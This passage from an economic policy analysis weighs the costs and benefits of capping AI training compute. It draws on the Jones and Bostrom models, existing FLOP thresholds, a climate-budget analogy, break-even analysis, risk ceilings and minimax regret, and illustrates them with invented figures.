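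Nordhaus's reply is weakest for AI where it relies on learning. Warming takes decades, so governments can observe it and tighten their policies. People might recover from smaller AI accidents and learn from them, as the airlines did from the 737 MAX, but a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to correct the mistake. How reassuring his argument is depends on whether smaller accidents happen first and resemble the one that would cause a permanent loss of control.

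His objection to unlimited willingness to pay is stronger. If an analyst counts only people alive today, the loss cannot exceed 8.3 billion deaths, so the expected harm is finite. It can still outweigh everything else in the estimate. If the illustrative cap of 10²⁵ FLOP lowered the chance of human extinction by an assumed 0.1 percentage points, it would avoid 8.3 million expected deaths, about 400 times the highest figure for biological attacks in the earlier illustration.

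An equally small increase in the chance of extinction would outweigh those other benefits by just as much. A cap could cause such an increase if it allowed a less careful developer to take the lead, or if training compute jumped suddenly when the cap ended. An analyst who lets the small chance of extinction dominate the estimate therefore has to know whether a cap would raise or lower that chance, and no survey of experts has covered that question for a cap on training compute.

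## The benefits a limit gives up

A government that caps training compute also gives up whatever good the forbidden models would have done. Forgone benefits are the benefits people would get in the baseline minus those they get under the limit. Analysts therefore need to calculate them with the same baseline, period and estimate of the delay that they use for avoided harm.

### Counting what people lose

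The lost benefits include the output companies would have produced with better models, delayed research results, and medical advances that come too late for some patients. They exclude the benefits people can still get from existing models, which stay in use under the illustrative cap.

Suppose that without the cap AI would add $500 billion a year to a country's output, and that existing models could deliver $350 billion of this. The cap puts only the other $150 billion at risk. If it delays the new models by two years and foreign models replace a quarter of the loss, the forgone benefit is

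$150 billion × 2 × (1 − 0.25) = $225 billion

All of these inputs are assumptions. An analyst who compared AI with no AI at all would get $750 billion, but that would be the same mistake as crediting a cap with preventing all AI-assisted crime.

A cap on training runs delays new models, but companies can spend the years it takes to reorganise their work around a new technology doing so with the models they already have. The cap might even help them, because chips that developers cannot use for a large training run can serve customers instead. A hardware cap could slow both the development of new models and the use of current ones, with a loss of customer services like the one in Gan's models. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any intervention to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally to speed it up.

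Slow adoption also postpones much of the loss. If businesses adopt the new models at a steady pace over six years, a two-year delay costs only $50 billion in the first two years, before allowing for foreign models. The total eventually reaches $300 billion, because every later stage of adoption also comes two years late.

### Simulating the lost output

An economic model could replace the assumed $150 billion with a calculation. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links investment in AI to computing power, computing power to the share of work AI can do, and that share to economic output. Users can cap the size of training runs and compare the result with an uncapped simulation. No one appears to have used GATE or any similar model to publish an estimate of the output lost under such a cap.

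In GATE, the compute used to train the largest model determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute available for running models determines how much of that work it does. A cap on training runs restricts the range of tasks but leaves companies free to run more copies of existing models. Above a starting level of effective compute, each tenfold increase raises the share of tasks AI can do by the same amount, until it can do them all.

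In a simplified, invented example, today's largest model can do 20% of tasks, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 percentage points. At the growth rates given earlier, effective compute grows 15-fold in a year without the illustrative cap, and the share of tasks that the best model can do rises to about 32%. Under the cap, the share stays at 20% because today's largest model remains the best available.

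Suppose also that the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions and that AI labour is unlimited. If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − the automated share). After one year, the capped economy then produces about 15% less than it would have without the cap. If displaced workers stop working instead, the remaining tasks keep output at its old level with or without the cap, so the cap doesn't reduce it. GATE allows either of these extreme assumptions but nothing in between.

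Epoch AI also warns that GATE leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which could make its estimates of economic gains too low. This matters for a cap because some of the largest expected benefits of AI are in medicine and science. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, so its predicted date for automation could be too early. In the model, a benevolent planner makes the investments, so it cannot be used to predict how competing companies would respond to a cap.

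### Putting lives and money in one unit

Economists compare lost output with avoided deaths by using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a measure expected to prevent one death among them. Together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of one statistical life. This value measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

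Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million or more. At $10 million per death, the $225 billion of forgone benefits equals the value of preventing 22,500 deaths. In the earlier illustrations, the cap avoids $75 billion of cyber harm and, in the worst case, about 20,000 deaths from biological attacks, for a total benefit of $275 billion, which is $50 billion more than the forgone benefits. With safeguards against biological misuse, the cap avoids only 2,100 of those deaths, and the total falls to $96 billion, less than half the forgone benefits.

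Some of the benefits a limit gives up are lives the delayed models would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). If the delayed models would have prevented 1% of these deaths from the start (an assumed share), the illustrative cap's first delay of 4.2 years would lead to about 2.6 million more deaths. That is far more than the number of deaths from biological attacks the cap would prevent, but less than a third of the 8.3 million expected deaths it would avoid by lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

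The 1% is probably too high for the first few years. Bostrom expects AI systems short of full human-level ability to bring few quick reductions in mortality, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most patients.

### When growth is worth an extinction risk

In the extreme case, the same technology could make everyone much richer or kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how long society should use such a technology. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should continue as long as

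δ × v(c) < g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, and yearly consumption was about $40,000 per person, so v(c) is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the expected loss is worth 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so continuing is worthwhile. Jones made up both of the paper's risk levels, 1% and 2%, to illustrate the trade-off.

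As people get richer, they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them, so v(c) rises until the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption, relative to today | Extinction risk accepted |
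|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop immediately in all three cases, because the expected loss is then worth 12% of consumption.

When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount of well-being. With γ at 2 and Jones's other values, well-being is 7 − 1 ÷ c, where c is consumption relative to today. It is 6 now and can never exceed 7. A one-time gamble on infinite consumption is therefore worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven, or about 14%.

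If AI lengthens lives, the acceptable extinction risk rises, because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra consumption does. In an interview with SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. Forecasts of AI's effect on medicine can therefore matter more than forecasts of economic growth.

Jones's simple model cannot estimate the value of a delay, because it assumes that nothing becomes safer while society waits. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to cover pauses. Houlden's original code had an error that sometimes kept it from finding the best pause. With the corrected code, published in August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

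### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that companies will develop advanced AI anyway and examines how much society should spend to make it safer. It starts from the premise that a person whose life is valued at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the spending removes the whole risk, this amount comes to about 5 to 10% of income a year when spread over 10 to 20 years.

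Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that societies will accept large losses to avoid deaths, but Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4% may not have been the right amount to give up. People could also see the disease spreading, whereas the size of the risk from AI is disputed.

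The model has one period of about ten years, at the end of which humanity either survives or goes extinct. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations, and counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP every year.

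Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs in which optimal spending was zero fell to 13%.

Spending nothing is best when the risk is low or hard to reduce. In Jones's approximation, this happens when

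effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is the share of removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 0.3 and the best budget is zero.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the paper's value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. At $100,000 per percentage point, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The formulas appear to include ten years of spending in the effect on risk but only one year in the cost.

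If all ten years count as a cost, spending is worthwhile under the baseline assumptions only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Average spending in the simulations would also be lower. The median AI researcher's estimate in the AI Impacts surveys, 5% or 10%, is above that threshold, though it covers all future time and includes outcomes other than extinction. So large spending could still be right for someone who expects much of that risk to fall within the next decade.

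Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the right budget for making AI safer is at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which is far above current spending. But even a correct safety budget would not show how much output a government should give up through a compute cap. In the model, mitigation spending lowers the risk while AI development continues. A cap reduces output by delaying AI, funds no safety research by itself, and might lower the risk by less than spending the value of the lost output on research would, or even raise it. Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, which would probably also slow development a little by making compute more expensive.

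The value of life can still be used to judge a cap directly. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each person, or about $3.4 trillion for the 340 million people in the United States. That is 15 times the $225 billion assumed cost of the cap. If the cap raised the risk by the same amount, the $3.4 trillion would be a loss.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

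The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people who compare advanced AI to Russian roulette overlook how many people will die without it. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His analysis considers only people alive today, and most versions of it assume that a successful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

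In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. This is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. The result also depends on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

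A more useful version allows society to wait while safety research reduces the risk. If p is the initial risk, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ today's death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, the best waiting time is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula with Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400 a year.

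| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 0.6 years |
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 75% | 7.9 years | 13.2 years | 4.5 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If it falls very slowly, waiting usually achieves too little, and if it falls very fast, a short wait is enough.

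In this model, waiting too long can do much less harm than launching too early. If the illustrative cap delays superintelligence by 4.2 years and the risk falls by 10% a year, the delay lowers average life expectancy by 1.6% when the initial risk is 20%, but raises it by 23% when the initial risk is 50%.

Bostrom then changes several assumptions. Placing less weight on distant years favours a longer wait, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now. Prioritising the old, the sick and the poor favours a shorter wait, because they have less time left and less to lose. If medicine cut today's death rates without superintelligence, that would also favour a longer wait.

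Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence to study. He therefore advises reaching that capability quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. A cap on training compute does nearly the opposite, since it slows progress towards that capability and doesn't guarantee a pause once developers reach it. He adds that a pause could push research into military programmes or become a permanent ban.

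In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's model implies that older people should favour an earlier launch, but only if they accept its assumptions about the risk.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong expects people to use *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a general case for acceleration, even though the paper assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. The reply is that the interests of people alive today may be one part of a more complete moral view, and so worth studying separately. Bostrom also says in a preface to the forum version that choosing the best timing would require considering other important factors. One is the effect on future generations. He showed in 2003 that even very long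 delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction and future people count morally.

### Learning about harm before or through use

Governments can also slow the use of AI instead of its development. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry chooses when to adopt a new technology. The technology makes output grow faster but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries might then be unable to stop using it. A disaster seems less likely the longer society goes without one.

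In their model, an industry should adopt the technology when its yearly gain is larger than

μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The loss covers the damage and the forgone output of the old technology.

Suppose three industries would each gain $1 billion a year from adoption but would lose different amounts in a disaster, and that these gains and losses stay constant. If μ starts at one third, λ is 10% a year and η is 50%, an industry that would lose $25 billion should adopt immediately. One that would lose $100 billion should wait 6.9 years, until μ has fallen to 20%, and one that would lose $400 billion should wait 22.5 years.

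Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology with faster growth can call for slower adoption, because its potential damage grows faster too and a short delay matters little compared with very large future gains. This holds only if the damage is large relative to the technology's productivity, as the abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* makes clear. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each industry would correct this, and a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries could also help. A compute cap is less precise, because it delays new models for hospitals as much as for industries where they could do great harm.

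The argument for waiting assumes that society learns about harms at the same speed however few industries use the technology. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people learn about harms from real use. Learning this way generally favours faster adoption, because people find problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can reverse it. In the invented example, if cautious adoption produced evidence at a tenth of the rate, the second industry would have to wait 69 years instead of 6.9.

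The appropriate model depends on the harm. Banks learn about AI-assisted fraud largely from actual attempts, but developers would have to learn about a permanent loss of control from tests and weaker AI models. The illustrative cap allows both kinds of learning about existing AI models but delays evidence about stronger ones.

### Doubts about pacing

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They find good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much full automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They also worry that governments would regulate badly. They still think preparation is justified, partly because a political backlash against AI could otherwise lead to poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new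 data centres.

Fist and colleagues therefore look for measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. They also want measures that target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, don't disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and are hard to misuse. Their 23 proposals include more transparency about automated research and better technology for verifying international agreements.

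The illustrative cap would do badly on most of these tests. It forbids every large training run, including runs for medical research, and the benefits are lost immediately, even if the models would have been safe. If only one country adopted it, that country's developers would fall behind less cautious rivals. The cap does better on existing AI because it does not restrict its use.

If pacing becomes necessary, Fist and Khan would set thresholds where automated research is likely to become dangerous. A company that passed one would have an incentive to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. This approach would give up few benefits if the danger never appeared, but it works only if regulators can recognise a dangerous level of automation before a company has gone far beyond it.

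## How harm estimates are used to choose a limit

Governments and campaigners have put forward compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a millionfold range. None of these numbers appears to come from a published estimate of the harm it would avoid. The people who chose them looked mainly at the size of existing models and at how much room to leave for better methods.

### Where the existing numbers come from

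The limits now in law are reporting thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must test it and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble calls training compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and says that the threshold should change as methods and hardware improve. It does not explain why the threshold is 10²⁵ rather than ten times higher or lower. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the law's costs and benefits does not explain this either, because negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later.

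The US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which no publicly known model had reached. The order named dangers such as models that help non-experts make biological weapons, but did not connect them to the threshold. The number was a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but several state bills also used 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), California's SB 1047 would initially have covered models above that amount. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. California's later AI safety law and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold.

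A rough compute threshold is good enough if passing it only triggers further scrutiny, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends. Banning training runs above the same threshold needs a stronger justification.

Proposals for bans give more reasons. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes that only one international research institution, called MAGIC, be allowed to train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti argues that computers have reached the processing power of the human brain, that GPT-4 already did better than most people on several professional and academic exams, and that some AI leaders expected human-level AI within a few years. These are reasons to worry about AI in general, and they would support a limit of 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP equally well. Miotti adds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less than 10²⁴ FLOP. This is relevant to the choice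 of number, but it concerns how much AI development the limit would restrict rather than the harm it would avoid.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty uses the same number for different reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have countries ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². The ban would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues expect models trained below the limit with mid-2025 methods to be safe, and they want a margin in case methods improve. They acknowledge that nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be, and they choose a low limit because one set too high could be catastrophic.

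The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP has a more practical basis, which is that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach it. Scher and colleagues base their case for the treaty as a whole on a roughly 10% chance of extinction, which they call unacceptable. They do not estimate how far a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would lower that chance, or how much less a ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would lower it.

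The technical appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, propose, as an example, banning training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. An international agency could lower these limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if developers could guarantee that stronger models were safe.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four set a training compute threshold above which they would ban a run. These thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Proposals under Miotti's name alone include thresholds of 10²¹, 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, though the consequences of exceeding them are not all the same.

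The choice makes a large difference in the illustration, where today's largest run is assumed to have used 10²⁷ FLOP. The table applies the earlier delay formula, with all its assumptions, to a case where algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Cap (FLOP) | Years until a capped run matches today's largest | Delay in years to a level due in 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.1 | 3.6 |
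| 10²⁵ | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 10²⁴ | 6.3 | 7.8 |

Lowering the cap from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ would add more than six years of delay. None of the proposals estimates how much harm the added delay would prevent.

### The climate comparison

Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, suggests limiting the growth of the largest training run instead of its size. The compute used could grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%, compared with more than 200% at the time. The limit starts at 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and reaches 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁷ in 2037. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

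Nardo takes the idea from the Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C. A shared number can unite people who want it for different reasons, so Nardo deliberately gives no specific justification for 0.2. Nardo mentions that training runs grew at this rate before the deep-learning boom of the 2010s, and that society needs five to ten years to adapt to a technology like ChatGPT, but neither point is an estimate of harm. The starting date is also a bargaining device, because a limit that started on the day of the negotiations would reward countries for delaying them.

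Climate policymakers use a temperature goal to set a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can still emit, and then use the budget to plan how fast to cut emissions. Scientists can convert the goal into a budget because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range from 0.27°C to 0.63°C. For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, people could emit another 1,150 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. At roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, that budget would last about 29 years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line, they would have to reach zero within about 58 years.

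| Step | Climate | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Warming well below 2°C | A maximum chance of catastrophe |
| Conversion | About 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes | Unknown |
| Budget | 1,150 billion tonnes | Unknown |
| Path | Falling yearly emissions | A cap for each year, as in Nardo's target |

For compute limits, a way to convert compute into risk is missing. Nardo proposes a path for compute but no goal for risk. A government could set a goal, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe, but would not know which path would meet it.

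Even a measured conversion would soon be out of date. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, one FLOP in 2036 will achieve as much as 59,000 do today, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2036 will warm the planet about as much as one emitted in 2026. Nardo allows for this by counting effective compute, so an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given score doubles a model's official total. If regulators counted every gain in this way, the raw compute they allowed would shrink by 47% a year with a threefold yearly gain (1.58 ÷ 3 = 0.53) and by 84% with a tenfold one.

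Governments chose the 2°C goal partly as a precaution, not from an estimate of avoided harm. Even in 2018, the optimal warming in Nordhaus's economic model was higher, at about 3.5°C by 2100. Climate scientists contributed by showing which emissions would meet the goal. No comparable knowledge exists for AI, so a government has to choose a compute limit in some other way.

### Marginal harm against marginal cost

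Economists generally advise tightening a limit until the next step would cost more than the harm it avoids. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in billions of dollars.

| Cap (FLOP) | Total harm avoided | Total cost | Harm avoided by the last step | Cost of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ | 160 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| 10²⁴ | 190 | 170 | 30 | 80 |

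The best cap is 10²⁵. The strictest cap, 10²⁴, also avoids more harm than it costs, but tightening the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ adds $80 billion in costs and avoids only $30 billion more in harm. An analyst who checked only whether each cap was better than no cap would approve all three.

This rule needs the most information, because the analyst must know how harm changes from one cap to the next. If the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ avoided $45 billion instead of $60 billion, the best cap would be 10²⁶. A 25% error in that one estimate would change the best cap tenfold, and estimates of AI harm are uncertain by much more than that.

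### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, officials calculate how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. They then have to judge only whether the rule is likely to prevent that much. US government guidance from 2003 recommends this method when agencies cannot put a number on an important benefit, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism.

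Suppose that a two-year cap costs 1% of world output a year, or about $2.4 trillion in all. The $75 billion of cyber harm avoided in the earlier illustration would equal about 3% of that cost. Preventing the 20,000 deaths from biological attacks in the earlier worst case would add $20 billion if preventing one death is worth $1 million, a worldwide average well below the $10 million that US agencies use. Together, these benefits from less misuse would equal about 4% of the cost.

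A small reduction in the risk of extinction would cover the rest. At $1 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion, so the cap breaks even on this benefit alone if it lowers the chance of extinction by

$2.4 trillion ÷ $8,000 trillion = 0.0003

or 0.03 percentage points. The table shows how this break-even point changes with other assumptions.

| Cost of the cap, share of world output a year | Break-even cut in risk, $1 million per life | Break-even cut in risk, $10 million per life |
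|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 points | 0.0003 points |
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.003 points |
| 5% | 0.15 points | 0.015 points |

A change of 0.03 percentage points is too small to measure, but it can be compared with existing estimates of the total risk. To reduce the risk by that much, the cap would have to remove 1% of the 3% risk of extinction that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, or 8% of the median superforecaster's 0.38%. People who disagree this much about the size of the risk could still agree that the cap is worth its cost if they think it would remove a tenth of the risk.

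They would also have to agree that the cap lowers the risk. Suppose it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, for instance by giving a less careful developer the lead. The expected reduction is then only a fifth of that amount (0.6 − 0.4), so to justify the cap, the possible reduction has to be 0.15 points instead of 0.03. If the two chances are equal, the expected reduction is zero, so no size of effect would justify the cap.

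Break-even analysis does not show which cap is best, because a stricter, more costly cap might also pass the test. Only comparing the marginal harm avoided with the marginal cost would show whether the extra strictness was worthwhile.

### Working back from a risk ceiling

A government can instead set a maximum permitted probability of catastrophe per period, called a risk ceiling, and look for a compute limit that keeps the risk below it. Koessler and colleagues describe how US nuclear regulators use such ceilings to decide which safety measures a plant needs.

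The compute cap needed to keep risk below a given ceiling depends on how steeply risk rises with compute. Suppose that a 10²⁷ FLOP run carries a 2% chance of catastrophe and the highest acceptable risk is 0.5%, so the risk has to fall by a factor of four. If each tenfold cut in compute halves the risk, the cap has to be 10²⁵ FLOP. If each tenfold cut divides the risk by ten, a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough. Both slopes are assumptions, and the resulting caps differ by a factor of 25.

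The AI Futures Project avoids this conversion by applying the ceiling to risk directly. In its example, each company must keep existential risk below 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors with access to its systems. Over an 18-month takeoff, a company that used its whole allowance would have a

1 − 0.99¹⁸ = 16.5%

chance of causing a catastrophe. With three such companies, the combined chance is about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴), close to the total of around 40% that the group gives for regulated development.

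The 1% monthly risk ceiling reflects what the group considers achievable. It would be set at the level the United States could reach on its own while staying ahead of China, and relaxed if China speeds up. The group calls this level "enormously high". Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about one in 73,000 an hour, or roughly 14,000 times the one-in-a-billion hourly limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure. A ceiling chosen this way sets how careful companies should be, but it is not evidence that the remaining risk is worth taking.

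The ceiling is the last of four options that the AI Futures Project proposes. The simplest is a temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Another would set minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. A third would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The group would start with the simpler rules and move to a ceiling once assessors were ready.

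It favors a ceiling on estimated risk because a company that switched to a safer but less efficient algorithm would get a lower estimate and could carry on. However, the estimates are subjective and much harder to check than shares of compute. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

Gan compared such rules in ten versions of the earlier model of a single AI company, each with a different assumption about how safety research might work. In every version, full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe.

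| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | Fall of 15 to 71 |
| Pause in capability research, with its compute moved to safety | Fall of 21 to 68 |
| Only older models for AI research | From a rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |
| Risk ceiling | From a rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |

The ceiling has both the best and the worst result. It slows development late, when existing models are already dangerous. The extra time helps only if safety research is productive enough then. Rules that move compute into safety research early lower the risk in every version.

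### Keeping both a ceiling and a deadline

A government that fears a foreign rival will want to limit delay as well as risk. Gan calculates when a government can guarantee both limits. In this scenario, the total hazard may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

The final model of the takeoff is the hardest to keep below the hazard ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, its hazard from use alone would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.84 times. At the productivity inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgements, each halving takes 2.94 months even if the company devotes all its compute to safety. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months available (the original 18 plus 12 months of permitted delay).

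If safety research is less productive, the work takes longer. The lowest productivity at which both promises are possible, relative to the inferred value, is

ln(hazard ÷ ceiling) ÷ (fastest rate of learning × months available)

or ln(57) ÷ (0.236 × 30), which is 0.57. Below that, no rule can keep both promises. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75% and the ceiling stayed the same, the formula would give about 0.35.

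A real plan must also leave compute for developing the models. Gan proposes that the company spend the first 12 months on safety alone and then follow its original schedule a year late. Its total compute will have quadrupled by then, so the same capability research will need an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. The company can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 0.69 of the inferred value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, whether another plan would work is an open question.

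Under the plan, customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. At the lowest productivity of safety research that works, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below the inferred value, a version with 7.5 months of safety work at the start would reduce customers' loss to 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce what customers lose under the same two promises.

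If the government keeps the ceiling and productivity is lower than inferred, the delay grows. In Gan's scenario, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling falls 12 months behind at the inferred productivity, 25 months behind at half of it and 52 at a quarter. A monthly ceiling alone can also leave the total risk high. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%.

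A fixed limit on compute does not become stricter when safety research progresses more slowly than expected, so uncertainty about that progress leads to higher risk rather than a longer delay.

### Minimising the worst regret

When people can't agree on probabilities, a government can compare the regret each option might lead to. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. The government works out the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

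The invented example below uses the two-year cap that costs $2.4 trillion and the same value of $1 million per life. The cap may lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points (a gain of $8 trillion), leave it unchanged, or raise it by 0.05 points (a loss of $4 trillion). A looser cap costs $0.6 trillion and has 40% of the effect in each case. Regrets are in trillions of dollars.

| Choice | If a cap lowers the risk | If it has no effect | If it raises the risk | Worst regret |
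|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Looser cap | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Strict cap | 0 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The looser cap has the smallest worst regret. If the government ignores the possibility that a cap raises the risk, the strict cap becomes the best choice because its worst regret falls to 2.4.

The method needs no probabilities, but it gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one, so whoever chooses the scenarios can largely determine the result. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they choose a low limit because too high a limit could be disastrous. Their argument is strongest if a worldwide treaty stops everyone, since a cap is then less likely to let a careless developer take the lead. A national cap makes the scenario in the fourth column harder to dismiss.

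### Taxing compute instead of capping it

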